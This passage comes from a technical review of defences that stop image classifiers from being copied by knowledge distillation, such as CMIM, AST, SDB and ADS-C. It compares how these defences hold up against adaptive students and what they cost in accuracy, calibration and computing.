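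This lock is stronger than SDB's in one respect, because a user without authorization gets nothing of value. For the same reason, it can't serve accurate predictions to everyone, which was the goal of SDB. An authorized customer sees the true logits and can save them or train any number of students.

In *Ungeneralizable Examples*, Ye (the first author of SDB) and Wang (2024) lock the data instead of the model. They alter pictures before publishing them so that one chosen network can learn from them and others can't. That network's design and starting weights serve as the key. The alterations keep its training gradients close to those from the original pictures, while moving the pictures' features away from the originals in a widely used image model. A copier could still train the chosen network and then distil it, so Ye and Wang add an "undistill" loss to hinder this. The method protects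 a dataset, though, and the chosen network isn't a commercial teacher.

Other recent work uses keys for different purposes. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) makes a model slow or unusable on unapproved chips. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) requires a user key, a user identifier and a credential before a model predicts correctly, and lowers accuracy on CIFAR-100 by an average of only 0.01 points. SDB lacks such per-user credentials, but here they control all use of the model, and an authorized user can still record its outputs. In *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) and *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026), the owner keeps the key secret and uses it to put a hidden mark into the teacher's outputs, and later to test whether a suspect model has picked up that mark.

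Grailoo, Abideen and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Distillation-based Attacks on Neural Network IP*, had already explained why locking a network's weights isn't enough to protect it. An attacker who buys a working chip can query it and distil its answers without knowing the key inside. Grailoo and colleagues tried hiding only the most important weights, but no version had low overhead and also resisted distillation, so they distorted the predictions for every user instead.

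### A separate endpoint for authorized users

A simpler method is for the API owner to give users different outputs according to their login. One endpoint could give ordinary customers the top class or the outputs of a defended classifier, while another gives licensees useful probabilities. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) suggests this arrangement for language models, with original reasoning for authorized users and edited reasoning for the rest. It also argues that preventing distillation may depend increasingly on access control and monitoring.

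With separate endpoints, the owner can cancel one customer's login immediately, limit the number of queries and log who asked for what. A stolen login is still a danger, but the owner can replace it without retraining anything. The owner needs only one model if the public endpoint returns only top classes, and two if it returns defended probabilities.

Authorized students would lose nothing. SDB's augmentation works without a lock, and Ye and colleagues tested it that way.

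| Data | Student | Augmented teacher, no lock | SDB, with key |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Five-layer network | 89.22% | 88.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNetC-20 | 92.83% | 92.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | 73.82% | 73.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | ShuffleNetV2 | 74.91% | 74.88% |

The unlocked teacher was at least slightly better each time. An owner can therefore offer the part of SDB that is most useful to licensees through a separate endpoint.

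SDB makes more sense where no server can check a login, such as on an offline device. Ye and colleagues name such devices as their next step. But a customer who holds the model's weights can search for the key by gradient descent, running as many queries as the device can handle without being monitored. Sealed hardware could hide the weights, but such hardware can usually check a credential too.

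## How the designs fare against students that adapt

Most of the tests so far used students that distilled in the standard way, at a temperature the owner had planned for. If a copier suspects a defence, they can train the student differently. Since 2021 researchers have published several methods for doing this, mostly aimed at nasty teachers, and the CMIM paper uses some of them to compare eight defences.

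### Flattening and averaging the false peaks

A nasty teacher often gives a few wrong classes almost as much probability as the right one. High-temperature composition (HTC), from Jandial and colleagues, flattens the teacher's output by dividing its logits by around 50 or more. It then mixes the flattened output with the true label, so that the right class stands out again, and trains the student on the mixture at $T=1$.

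For the four-class cat picture with $T=50$ and equal weight on the teacher and the label, the target is 0.639 for "cat", 0.128 for "dog", 0.123 for "fox" and 0.109 for "truck". Label smoothing with $\epsilon=0.5$ would give 0.625 for "cat" and 0.125 for each of the others. HTC's targets are therefore close to smoothed labels, and part of its students' gain may come from smoothing. On CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 scored about two points higher with a nasty teacher than alone, but the student trained alone used ordinary labels, and Jandial and colleagues don't report a student trained with label smoothing.

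Their other method, a sequence of contrastive models, reuses the kind of training that produced the nasty teacher. The copier trains a classifier to stay accurate while moving away from the nasty teacher's outputs, then another that moves away from the first, and so on for up to four models including the teacher. Averaging them cancels many false resemblances, because each model has different ones. On CIFAR-100 the average had a KL divergence of 5.8 from a normal ResNet-18, compared with 14.6 for the nasty teacher. But the copier needs true labels to train the extra models, and with those it could also train a normal teacher from scratch. The students' high accuracy in this experiment (ShuffleNetV2 reached 75.23%, compared with 74.43% from a normal teacher) therefore doesn't show how much they learned from the nasty teacher.

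*Averager Student* (Keser and Toreyin, 2023) uses a simpler method, replacing the teacher's output for each picture with the mean output for all pictures that have the same label. This removes false peaks that vary from picture to picture, but also any true differences between those pictures. It would probably do little against AST, because Yilmaz and Keles found the peaks in much the same places for different pictures of a class.

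### Transforming the outputs

Markov knowledge distillation (MKD) puts a trainable transform between the teacher and the student. This Markov transform moves fixed shares of each class's probability to other classes, and the copier learns the shares during training. Yang and Ye report that the method also transfers knowledge from a teacher trained in one domain to a student in another.

Decoupled knowledge distillation (DKD) changes the loss. The ordinary KL divergence splits exactly into two parts:

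$$D(p\,\|\,q) = D(b_p\,\|\,b_q) + (1-p_y)\,D(\hat p\,\|\,\hat q)$$

Here $b_p$ holds two numbers, the probability $p_y$ of the right class and the total for all the others, and $\hat p$ holds the wrong-class probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. The factor $1-p_y$ makes the wrong classes count for little when the teacher is confident. DKD replaces it with a fixed weight. For the cat picture at $T=4$ the factor is 0.39, and Ye and colleagues tried weights of 4 and 8, so the wrong classes counted ten to twenty times as much. The larger weight helps the student if the ratios among the wrong-class probabilities are true, but does great damage if they are false. In the CMIM paper's tests, DKD produced both the best ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-100 and a VGG-11 student with 4.92% accuracy.

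### Keeping the teacher away from most of the student

In *Analyzing the Confidentiality of Undistillable Teachers in Knowledge Distillation*, Kundu, Sun and colleagues (2021) changed the student's design instead. Their "skeptical student" has an extra classifier partway through the network, and the teacher's outputs train only the layers up to that point. The true labels train the whole network, whose outputs also train another intermediate classifier. The copier can remove the extra classifiers after training.

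The method works by weakening the teacher's influence. With a nasty ResNet-50 teacher on CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 reached 72.47% accuracy when it distilled at the final layer and 77.19% when it distilled after the first of its four blocks, compared with 77.55% when trained alone. With a normal teacher, distilling that early lowered accuracy by up to 1.56 points. In the main results, skeptical students beat ordinary students of the same nasty teacher in all 12 cases, but in six they were less accurate than a student trained alone. Where they did better, self-distillation may explain the gain, since the students trained alone did not use it.

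One of the experiments is more relevant to API customers without data, because the copier had to generate its own inputs and used only the teacher's outputs in the student's loss. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary student reached 22.08% accuracy with a normal ResNet-50 as teacher and 20.95% with a nasty one. Skeptical students reached 80.71% and 79.93%, respectively. In this setting, the nasty teacher lowered the accuracy of either kind of student by only about one percentage point.

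*Corrector Student* (2025) uses feedback from the student to correct a teacher's misleading predictions before the student learns from them. It reports recovering the relationships between classes better than earlier methods. The CMIM paper's comparison covers neither this method nor skeptical students.

### Eight defences and seven student methods

Ye and colleagues distilled each defended teacher with standard distillation, MKD, DKD, HTC, averaging, Knockoff Nets and DIST. DIST trains the student to preserve the relations among the teacher's predictions instead of their exact values.

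Besides CMIM, the defences were nasty and semantic nasty teachers, the Stingy Teacher, label smoothing, and three methods that alter a finished classifier's outputs. One of these applies a reverse sigmoid function, another turns the student's gradient away from its usual direction, and the third trains a small network to alter the outputs. Ye and colleagues tested all eight defences on CIFAR-100 with four teacher–student pairs, and five of them also on Tiny-ImageNet with two pairs. They tested only the Stingy Teacher and CMIM on ImageNet, again with two pairs, and explain that the others took too much computing to run there.

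The table gives the best of the seven students for two of the CIFAR-100 pairs.

| Defence | ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | Best method | VGG-16 to ShuffleNetV2 | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LS student, no teacher | 78.76% | | 72.65% | |
| Gradient-turning | 78.79% | MKD | 72.86% | Averaging |
| Small altering network | 79.06% | MKD | 73.75% | MKD |
| Reverse sigmoid | 78.88% | DIST | 73.55% | Standard |
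| Nasty teacher | 79.26% | DKD | 72.83% | Averaging |
| Semantic nasty teacher | 78.82% | DKD | 73.17% | MKD |
| Stingy Teacher | 79.02% | MKD | 72.67% | MKD |
| Label smoothing | 79.37% | DKD | 73.52% | MKD |
| CMIM | 78.64% | Averaging | 72.53% | Standard |

At least one of the seven methods produced a student that beat the LS student in each of the 38 combinations of an earlier defence and a teacher–student pair across the three datasets. MKD did so in 34 combinations and HTC in only four. With CMIM, none of the seven methods did so on any of the eight pairs.

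The conclusion about the earlier defences is better supported on Tiny-ImageNet than on CIFAR-100. Half of the 28 winning margins on CIFAR-100 are below 0.2 points, and each winner is the best of seven attempts, so some of these margins could be due to chance. The margins on Tiny-ImageNet range from 0.32 to 1.11 points, which is more than the 0.1 or 0.2 points by which repeated runs of the same method mostly differed.

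### What the small margins can support

The best students of CMIM teachers scored 0.03 to 0.25 percentage points below the LS student. The closest, a DKD student on Tiny-ImageNet, scored 60.58% against 60.61%, a difference of three images in 10,000. On CIFAR-100, the four margins were 0.07 to 0.12 points, about as large as the variation between runs.

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on these margins. In all eight pairs, the best student of the CMIM teacher was less accurate than the best student of every other defence tested on that pair. The gap to the next-lowest was about 0.14 points on CIFAR-100 and between 0.33 and 0.84 on the two larger datasets. MKD, which had beaten nearly everything else, was 0.2 to 1.3 points less accurate than the LS student when used with a CMIM teacher. If MKD's earlier gains had come only from better training, they should have appeared with CMIM too. The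 outputs of CMIM teachers do seem to be less useful to these students.

A VGG-11 student that learned from a CMIM ResNet-50 through DIST scored 71.86%, against 71.94% for the LS student. Ye and colleagues concede that this might look like a success for the copier if a reader adds the variation to the average, but they argue that this comparison isn't fair. They trained both students again with five random seeds.

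| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LS student | 72.28% | 71.83% | 72.06% | 72.25% | 71.53% |
| Student of CMIM teacher | 72.01% | 71.74% | 71.93% | 72.12% | 71.27% |
| Gap in points | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

The LS student was more accurate in all five comparisons, which would happen about once in 32 tries if the two methods were equally good. This evidence depends on pairing students by seed, which is reasonable if the seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the images for both. Accuracy varied much more between seeds than between methods, from 71.53% to 72.28% for the LS student alone, so without the pairing, the average gap of 0.18 points would be well within the variation between seeds.

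The check covers one of 56 combinations. The DKD student that missed by three images didn't get one.

### How they chose the baseline

The LS student needs a smoothing factor $\epsilon$. Ye and colleagues tried 13 values from 0.01 to 0.9 and write that they picked one that gave "a classification accuracy exceeding that of all knockoff students". Taken literally, this means the LS baseline is more accurate than the CMIM students because the researchers picked $\epsilon$ to make it so. The rule can't have held for the other defences, whose students beat the same baseline. Ye and colleagues may only mean that they picked the most accurate LS student, which would be fair in principle, since a copier would do the same.

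Even then, choosing the best of several noisy results inflates that result. If five of the 13 values were equally good and each result was an average over three runs, the variation reported on CIFAR-100 would make the best of the five 0.05 to 0.12 points too high by luck, which is most of CMIM's margin in three of the four pairs. In the five-seed check, the LS student averaged 71.99%, slightly above its 71.94% in the main comparison, so that baseline doesn't look inflated.

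The ResNet-18 baseline is also odd because, at 78.76%, it is more accurate than the CMIM ResNet-50 teacher, which scored 78.72%. A student that reproduced all the teacher's predictions would therefore have counted as a failure. Students that also use labels can outperform their teachers, so passing the test is possible, but a competitor who could train such a good ResNet-18 alone would have little reason to copy this teacher. Elsewhere in the paper, a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary labels scores only 76.05%. Label smoothing would have to add 2.7 points to explain the difference, far more than the 0.6 that Müller and colleagues found with a ResNet-56, so the two networks probably had different training settings.

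The comparison also has no row for an undefended teacher. It therefore shows that a copier doesn't beat this baseline against CMIM, but not how much CMIM lowers the copier's accuracy.

### Copiers with fixed settings

The LS student was tried with 13 settings, and most of the knockoff students with only one. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, Ye and colleagues softened the teacher's outputs at $T=4$ unless a method required a different temperature, and on ImageNet they used $T=1$. Standard distillation always put 90% of the weight on the teacher. For DKD, they chose between two pairs of weights.

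This affected HTC most. Jandial and colleagues searched over temperatures up to 100 (200 on Tiny-ImageNet), nine mixing weights and four multipliers for the teacher's part of the loss. Ye and colleagues ran it at $T=20$ on the two smaller datasets, well below the temperatures recommended for the method, and list a weight of 0.01. If this weight is the teacher's share of the loss, as the same symbol is in their standard distillation, the teacher could hardly have influenced the student. HTC's failures against CMIM and most of the other defences are therefore weak evidence for those defences.

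They argue that the earlier defences fail because a copier who finds the right power $\alpha$ can raise the CMI of those teachers' outputs and learn from them. This makes the fixed temperature harder to justify. CMIM keeps the peak CMI lower, which is a good reason to expect a search over $\alpha$ to help less. But they only measured the CMI at different values of $\alpha$ and didn't let the copiers search for the best one.

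None of the seven methods was a response to CMIM. Three came from cooperative distillation, and the others predate CMIM. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved their models are undistillable.

### What an adaptive test would contain

Researchers who defend classifiers against adversarial images ran into this problem earlier. Their defences often stopped standard attacks but failed against attacks written specifically for them. Good practice in that field is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, to write at least one attack against its mechanism, and to suspect a bug when an attack does unexpectedly badly.

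Researchers would read many distillation results differently if they suspected that the attack was badly set up. A copier with labels can always ignore the teacher, so if its student finishes far below the LS student, the copier used bad settings. This happened when DKD left a student of a nasty teacher at 6%, and when standard distillation left a student of AST at 4%. Such large losses don't show whether better settings would give a gain.

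An attack on CMIM could start from the small differences that remain among its outputs for one class. The copier averages the logarithms of the teacher's probabilities over each class, using the true label or the teacher's top class, and then magnifies each picture's distance from that average by a factor $k$:

$$\log p'_j = \bar a_y + k\,(\log p_j - \bar a_y) + \text{constant}$$

Here $\bar a_y$ is the average for class $y$, and the constant makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The earlier pair of nearly identical outputs was (0.998, 0.0011, 0.0009) and (0.998, 0.0009, 0.0011). With $k=10$, the first becomes about (0.997, 0.0027, 0.0004). The ratio between the wrong classes rises from 1.2 to 7.4, while the probability of the right class hardly changes. Sharpening with a power of 10 would increase the ratio by the same amount but reduce the probabilities of both wrong classes almost to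 zero.

The attack would fail if the remaining differences were only noise from training. That failure would be much stronger evidence for CMIM than the failure of another general method. A thorough test would also include queries that CMIM's training never covered, such as blends of pictures from two classes.

The copier and the LS student should get the same number of tuning runs. The tester should choose the temperature, the teacher's weight and $\epsilon$ on held-out images and use the test images only once, at the end. Any training improvement that doesn't need the teacher, such as a skeptical student's self-distillation, should also be included in the baseline. The tests should also include an ordinary teacher. If the attack can't beat the LS student even with that teacher, it is too weak to evaluate a defence.

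Detecting a difference of 0.1 points would also take more runs. Judging by the five-seed check, about eight pairs of students with matching seeds would usually be enough. Without matching seeds, it would take around 160 students of each kind.

Neither AST nor SDB has been tested against anything like this, and the CMIM paper's comparison includes neither. Yilmaz and Keles tested AST only against students that used standard distillation at the owner's temperature, so an adaptive test would begin by lowering the temperature and the teacher's weight. SDB's lock failed at $T=1$ on CIFAR-10, and the obvious next steps are to repeat that test on CIFAR-100 and to search for the key by gradient descent.

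In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) ran nine configurations of language-model defences through one standardized pipeline. A shared pipeline would also help classifier research, where groups use different students, temperatures and baselines. But it can't replace attacks written for each defence, because an owner can tune a defence to a fixed pipeline.

As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a test of CMIM, AST or SDB. The language-model defence from Fang and colleagues uses a different measure of CMI, so its results don't test CMIM. The Stingy Teacher has had two outside tests, and the results depended heavily on the choice of student. Most of the students that Yilmaz and Keles trained on its outputs lost a lot of accuracy, but when Ye and colleagues tried seven methods, at least one always beat the LS student.

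## What the defences cost in accuracy, calibration and computing

A defence that stops copiers may still leave the owner or customers worse off. The owner may lose accuracy and pay for more computing, and customers may get less useful probabilities. Ullah and Khojasteh propose a break-even rule for accuracy, under which a defence is no better than deploying a worse model if it lowers the copier's accuracy by only one point for each point the teacher loses. If the copier has labels, the only loss that counts is the gain it would have got from a normal teacher.

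### The teacher's accuracy

The table compares classifiers with and without a defence. The figures for nasty teachers and AST come from Yilmaz and Keles. Those for SDB come from Ye and colleagues, who designed it, and those for the Stingy Teacher and CMIM come from the Ye group that designed CMIM.

| Defence | Data and network | Ordinary | Defended | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stingy Teacher | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 77.81% | 77.81% | 0 |
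| Nasty teacher | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.03% | 94.37% | −0.66 |
| Nasty teacher | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.28% | 77.80% | −0.48 |
| AST | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.03% | 94.61% | −0.42 |
| AST | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.28% | 76.61% | −1.67 |
| AST | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 77.55% | 77.85% | +0.30 |
| SDB | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.05% | 94.30% | −0.75 |
| SDB | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.24% | 77.30% | −0.94 |
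| SDB | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 77.75% | 76.98% | −0.77 |
| CMIM | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 77.81% | 78.72% or 77.93% | +0.91 or +0.12 |

Most of these changes are under one percentage point, and the smallest could be due to chance. The SDB paper, for example, reports the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 as 78.24% in one table and 78.09% in another. AST's gain of 0.30 points with a ResNet-50 is therefore weak evidence that the defence improves accuracy.

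AST's loss of 1.67 points with a ResNet-18 teacher is more serious. A competitor with the labelled data would have gained 0.84 points by distilling the normal teacher into another ResNet-18, so the owner gives up about twice as much accuracy as the competitor is denied. A competitor training a ShuffleNetV2 would have gained 2.28 points, which is more than the owner loses. These figures come from an early version of the AST paper, in which the ResNet-18 student scored 65.90%. The teacher in a later version, whose student fell to 44.01%, may have had a different accuracy.

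The sparse targets seem to cause most of AST's loss. Without sparsity, which the protection depends on, the teacher's accuracy rose to 77.87%.

SDB's licensees also get less accurate predictions if they use the key. The three teachers scored 1.70 to 3.81 points lower on keyed pictures than ordinary classifiers did on plain ones. A licensee can avoid this loss by sending plain pictures for predictions and keyed ones only for distillation. The augmentation that helps authorized students also lowers a teacher's accuracy, by about 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on CIFAR-100, even without the lock. An owner who offers an augmented teacher through a separate endpoint would therefore do better to keep an ordinary model for everyone else.

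ADS-C does not lower the teacher's accuracy, because it limits the change to each output so that the top class stays the same. Without this limit, Ullah and Khojasteh would have had to lower teacher accuracy by 27.5 points on CIFAR-100, 32.9 on CIFAR-10 and 22.2 on Tiny-ImageNet to harm students as much. When the outputs were first softened to $T=4$, changes at a strength that had almost no effect on unsoftened outputs lowered teacher accuracy by 25.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 29.1 on CIFAR-10.

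### Whether CMIM improves accuracy

The two accuracies for the CMIM ResNet-50 differ by 0.79 points, nearly as much as the larger of the two gains. The 78.72% appears in the comparison of defences and again beside the calibration results. The 77.93% appears in a list of ten CIFAR-100 networks that Ye and colleagues say they trained with the same recipe. They don't explain the difference, which could come from a different random seed or a different weight on the CMI term.

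All ten networks in that list were more accurate with CMIM, by 0.05 to 1.32 points, but eight gained less than half a point. Two networks on ImageNet gained 0.25 and 0.38 points, and two on Tiny-ImageNet gained 0.60 and 0.79. Ye and colleagues suggest that concentrated outputs make the classes easier to tell apart.

Part of the gain may come from their rule of rejecting any weight on the CMI term that lowered accuracy. If they measured accuracy on the test images, this rule would have kept most losses out of the results. They also write that CMIM gave the most accurate models of all the defences, but a VGG-16 trained with label smoothing scored 73.90% on CIFAR-100, compared with 73.84% for CMIM. The results are good evidence that CMIM doesn't reduce accuracy much, but weaker evidence that it improves accuracy.

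### Calibration

Only the CMIM paper measures calibration error, and only for one network on one dataset. These are its results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

| Training | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.42% | 77.81% |
| CMIM | 11.24% | 78.72% |
| Nasty teacher | 16.47% | 77.31% |
| Label smoothing | 21.48% | 78.45% |

Ye and colleagues describe CMIM's calibration as "on par" with ordinary training, which is generous because its calibration error is 1.8 points, or about a fifth, higher. The error is still much lower than for the other two defences, and without repeated runs it is unclear how much of the difference from ordinary training is due to chance.

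The table also doesn't show whether each classifier was overconfident or underconfident. A classifier's average confidence can differ from its accuracy by at most the ECE, so CMIM's could be anywhere from 67.5% to 90.0%. Overconfidence alone can't explain the ECE for label smoothing, because that would require an average confidence of 99.9%, and this classifier was trained towards a confidence of about 95%.

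An owner can often reduce such errors after training by choosing one temperature on held-out labelled pictures. This would suit CMIM, whose training already covers a range of temperatures, and might remove the difference from ordinary training. But one temperature corrects every output in the same direction. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) points out that the chosen temperature is usually above 1, which lowers confidence in correct but low-confidence predictions as well as in confident mistakes. If a defence changes some outputs much more than others, no single temperature can undo those changes.

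The main paper on SDB reports no calibration results, and the AST paper reports entropies but no ECE. Ye and colleagues left the Stingy Teacher out of their calibration table. Its ECE would probably be close to the ordinary classifier's, because removing very small probabilities barely changes the largest one.

### The near ties in ADS-C's outputs

ADS-C loses no utility for customers who use only the top class, but Ullah and Khojasteh call its utility loss exactly zero without that restriction. They acknowledge that customers who use the full probabilities do lose something, and measure this loss as a KL divergence of 0.8 to 0.9 between the original and served outputs on CIFAR-100. If the classifier was 99% sure of a picture's class, a divergence of that size would mean a served confidence of a little over 40%.

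They don't report ECE, but their other results imply that it is high at the strongest setting. At that setting, the uncapped defence would change the top class on more than 80% of pictures. On these pictures, ADS-C keeps the top class ahead of its strongest rival by at most 0.05 in log-probability. The rival then has at least 95% of the top class's probability, which limits the top class to about 51%.

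Even if all the other pictures had a confidence of 100%, the average would be at most 61%. The CIFAR-100 teacher is right on 71.2% of pictures, so its ECE must be at least 10%, and the CIFAR-10 teacher is right on 92.7%, so its ECE must be at least 31%. Changing the temperature wouldn't fix this properly, because a picture on which the classifier was almost certain and one on which it was nearly undecided can both come back as near ties, and the customer can't tell which was which.

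### When the true class is missing

ECE measures calibration only for the top class, so it misses the most serious damage truncation can do. Log loss, the cross-entropy with the true label, shows this damage clearly. Suppose a classifier mistakes a picture of a fox for a cat, and the owner keeps the top two classes.

| Output | Cat | Dog | Fox | Truck | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 2.30 |
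| Top two only | 0.706 | 0.294 | 0 | 0 | infinite |

The log loss of the original output is $-\ln 0.1 = 2.30$. After truncation it is $-\ln 0$, which is infinite, and one such picture makes the average over any number of pictures infinite. The only change that affects ECE is the rise in confidence in "cat" from 0.600 to 0.706.

Changing the temperature doesn't help, because a zero stays zero at any temperature. The customer can replace the zeros with small positive values, for example by mixing in 4% of a vector that gives all four classes equal probability. "Fox" then gets a probability of 0.01 and the log loss is 4.61, which is finite but still twice the original. The customer also has to guess how much to mix in, because too little leaves large penalties on pictures like this one and too much makes the good predictions worse.

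How often the true class is left out depends on how many classes the owner keeps. If the owner keeps the top 20 of 100 and the true class is nearly always among them, most customers will never notice. The true class will be missing for unusual pictures that the classifier gets badly wrong, which is when a customer has most reason to look beyond the first answer.

### Customers who need more than the top class

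Some customers want a ranked list of alternatives, such as a doctor who checks the second and third most likely diagnoses. The Stingy Teacher keeps the classes it lists in the right order. AST's false peaks can put unrelated classes on the list. The SDB paper plots outputs for users without the key, softened at $T=4$, that give a high probability to an unrelated class. ADS-C pushes up classes that the teacher ranked low. CMIM has a milder effect. Because it pulls the outputs for all cat pictures towards one vector, it would tend to return the same second choice for most of them, even for a cat that looks unusually like a fox.

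Combining models is another common use. Suppose the customer has a second classifier that gives the fox picture 0.05 for "cat", 0.04 for "dog", 0.90 for "fox" and 0.01 for "truck". The customer could multiply the two classifiers' probabilities class by class and rescale the results. With the original output, "fox" wins with 69%. With the truncated one, "fox" stays at zero whatever the second classifier gives it, and "cat" wins with 75%. Averaging is safer here, since "fox" still comes first with 0.45.

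Small probabilities also matter when mistakes have very different costs. Suppose a further test costs 1 unit and a missed cancer costs 100. The hospital should order the test whenever the probability of cancer is above 1%. If a classifier gives 0.95 to "harmless", 0.03 to "infection" and 0.02 to "cancer", not testing has an expected cost of 2, so the test is worthwhile. An API that shows only the top two classes returns zero for "cancer", and a hospital that treats this as the true probability doesn't order the test.

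Customers who send doubtful cases to a person need confidence scores that rank pictures correctly, even if the scores are inaccurate. Truncation can change that ranking. For example, two pictures might have the outputs (0.50, 0.45, 0.03, 0.02) and (0.45, 0.20, 0.20, 0.15). A customer with time to check only one would choose the second, which has the lower confidence. If the owner keeps only the top two classes and rescales them to sum to 1, the confidences become 0.53 and 0.69, and the customer checks the first picture instead. Such changes should be rare for confident outputs, but the pictures near the cut-off for human review are the doubtful ones.

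Changing the temperature can also change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. In an example from *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), two inputs have confidences of 0.576 and 0.512 at $T=1$, but 0.411 and 0.428 at $T=3$. According to the paper, few inputs should change order in this way. Such a change can't happen with only two classes.

### Training time and cost per query

The Stingy Teacher is almost free. The owner needs no new training, only a search for the highest logits on each query.

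AST needs extra computing to generate its adversarial images. Each image takes 40 steps, and each step runs the network forwards and backwards once, as ordinary training does for one image. Preparing the whole training set therefore takes about as much computing as 40 epochs (passes through the training data), a fifth of the 200 that Yilmaz and Keles used for ordinary CIFAR-100 networks. The owner also has to train the base model, and AST's own training processes two images for every one in ordinary training.

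SDB also requires a second network. Training it on both plain and keyed pictures roughly doubles the work of each epoch, and the comparisons with other networks' outputs add some more.

Training with CMIM on one V100 graphics processor took 5 hours 13 minutes for a ResNet on CIFAR-100 and 3 hours 25 minutes for a VGG-16. Ye and colleagues say this is slightly longer than ordinary training because they run extra images from each class through the network to estimate CMI. Sampling more powers adds little time, because the network runs only once per image and the powers are applied to its outputs.

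The extra time may not stay small, because it grows with the number of images per class the owner uses. Training on an image takes about three times as much computing as a forward pass, so training on a batch of 128 takes about as much as 384 forward passes. Running one extra image for each of 100 classes adds 26%. Using eight per class, as the earlier work on CMI did, would roughly triple the computing. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and batches of 256, even one image per class would more than double it. Trying four weights on the CMI term, as Ye and colleagues did, also means training four classifiers, which takes about 21 hours for the ResNet.

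ADS-C does not change the teacher and needs only a small proxy, which Ullah and Khojasteh trained for 50 epochs on the CIFAR datasets. But every query requires two extra forward runs through copies of that proxy. On CIFAR-100, the proxy has 20 layers and the teacher 110. The computing that networks of this family need is roughly proportional to their depth, so the two runs add about 36% to each query. With the 56-layer teacher on CIFAR-10, they add about 71%. The share would be smaller with a much larger teacher and the same proxy.

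ADS-C's extra computing grows with the number of queries, while retraining happens once. Training the 110-layer teacher for 200 epochs on 50,000 images takes about as much computing as 30 million forward passes. ADS-C would use that much extra computing after about 80 million queries.
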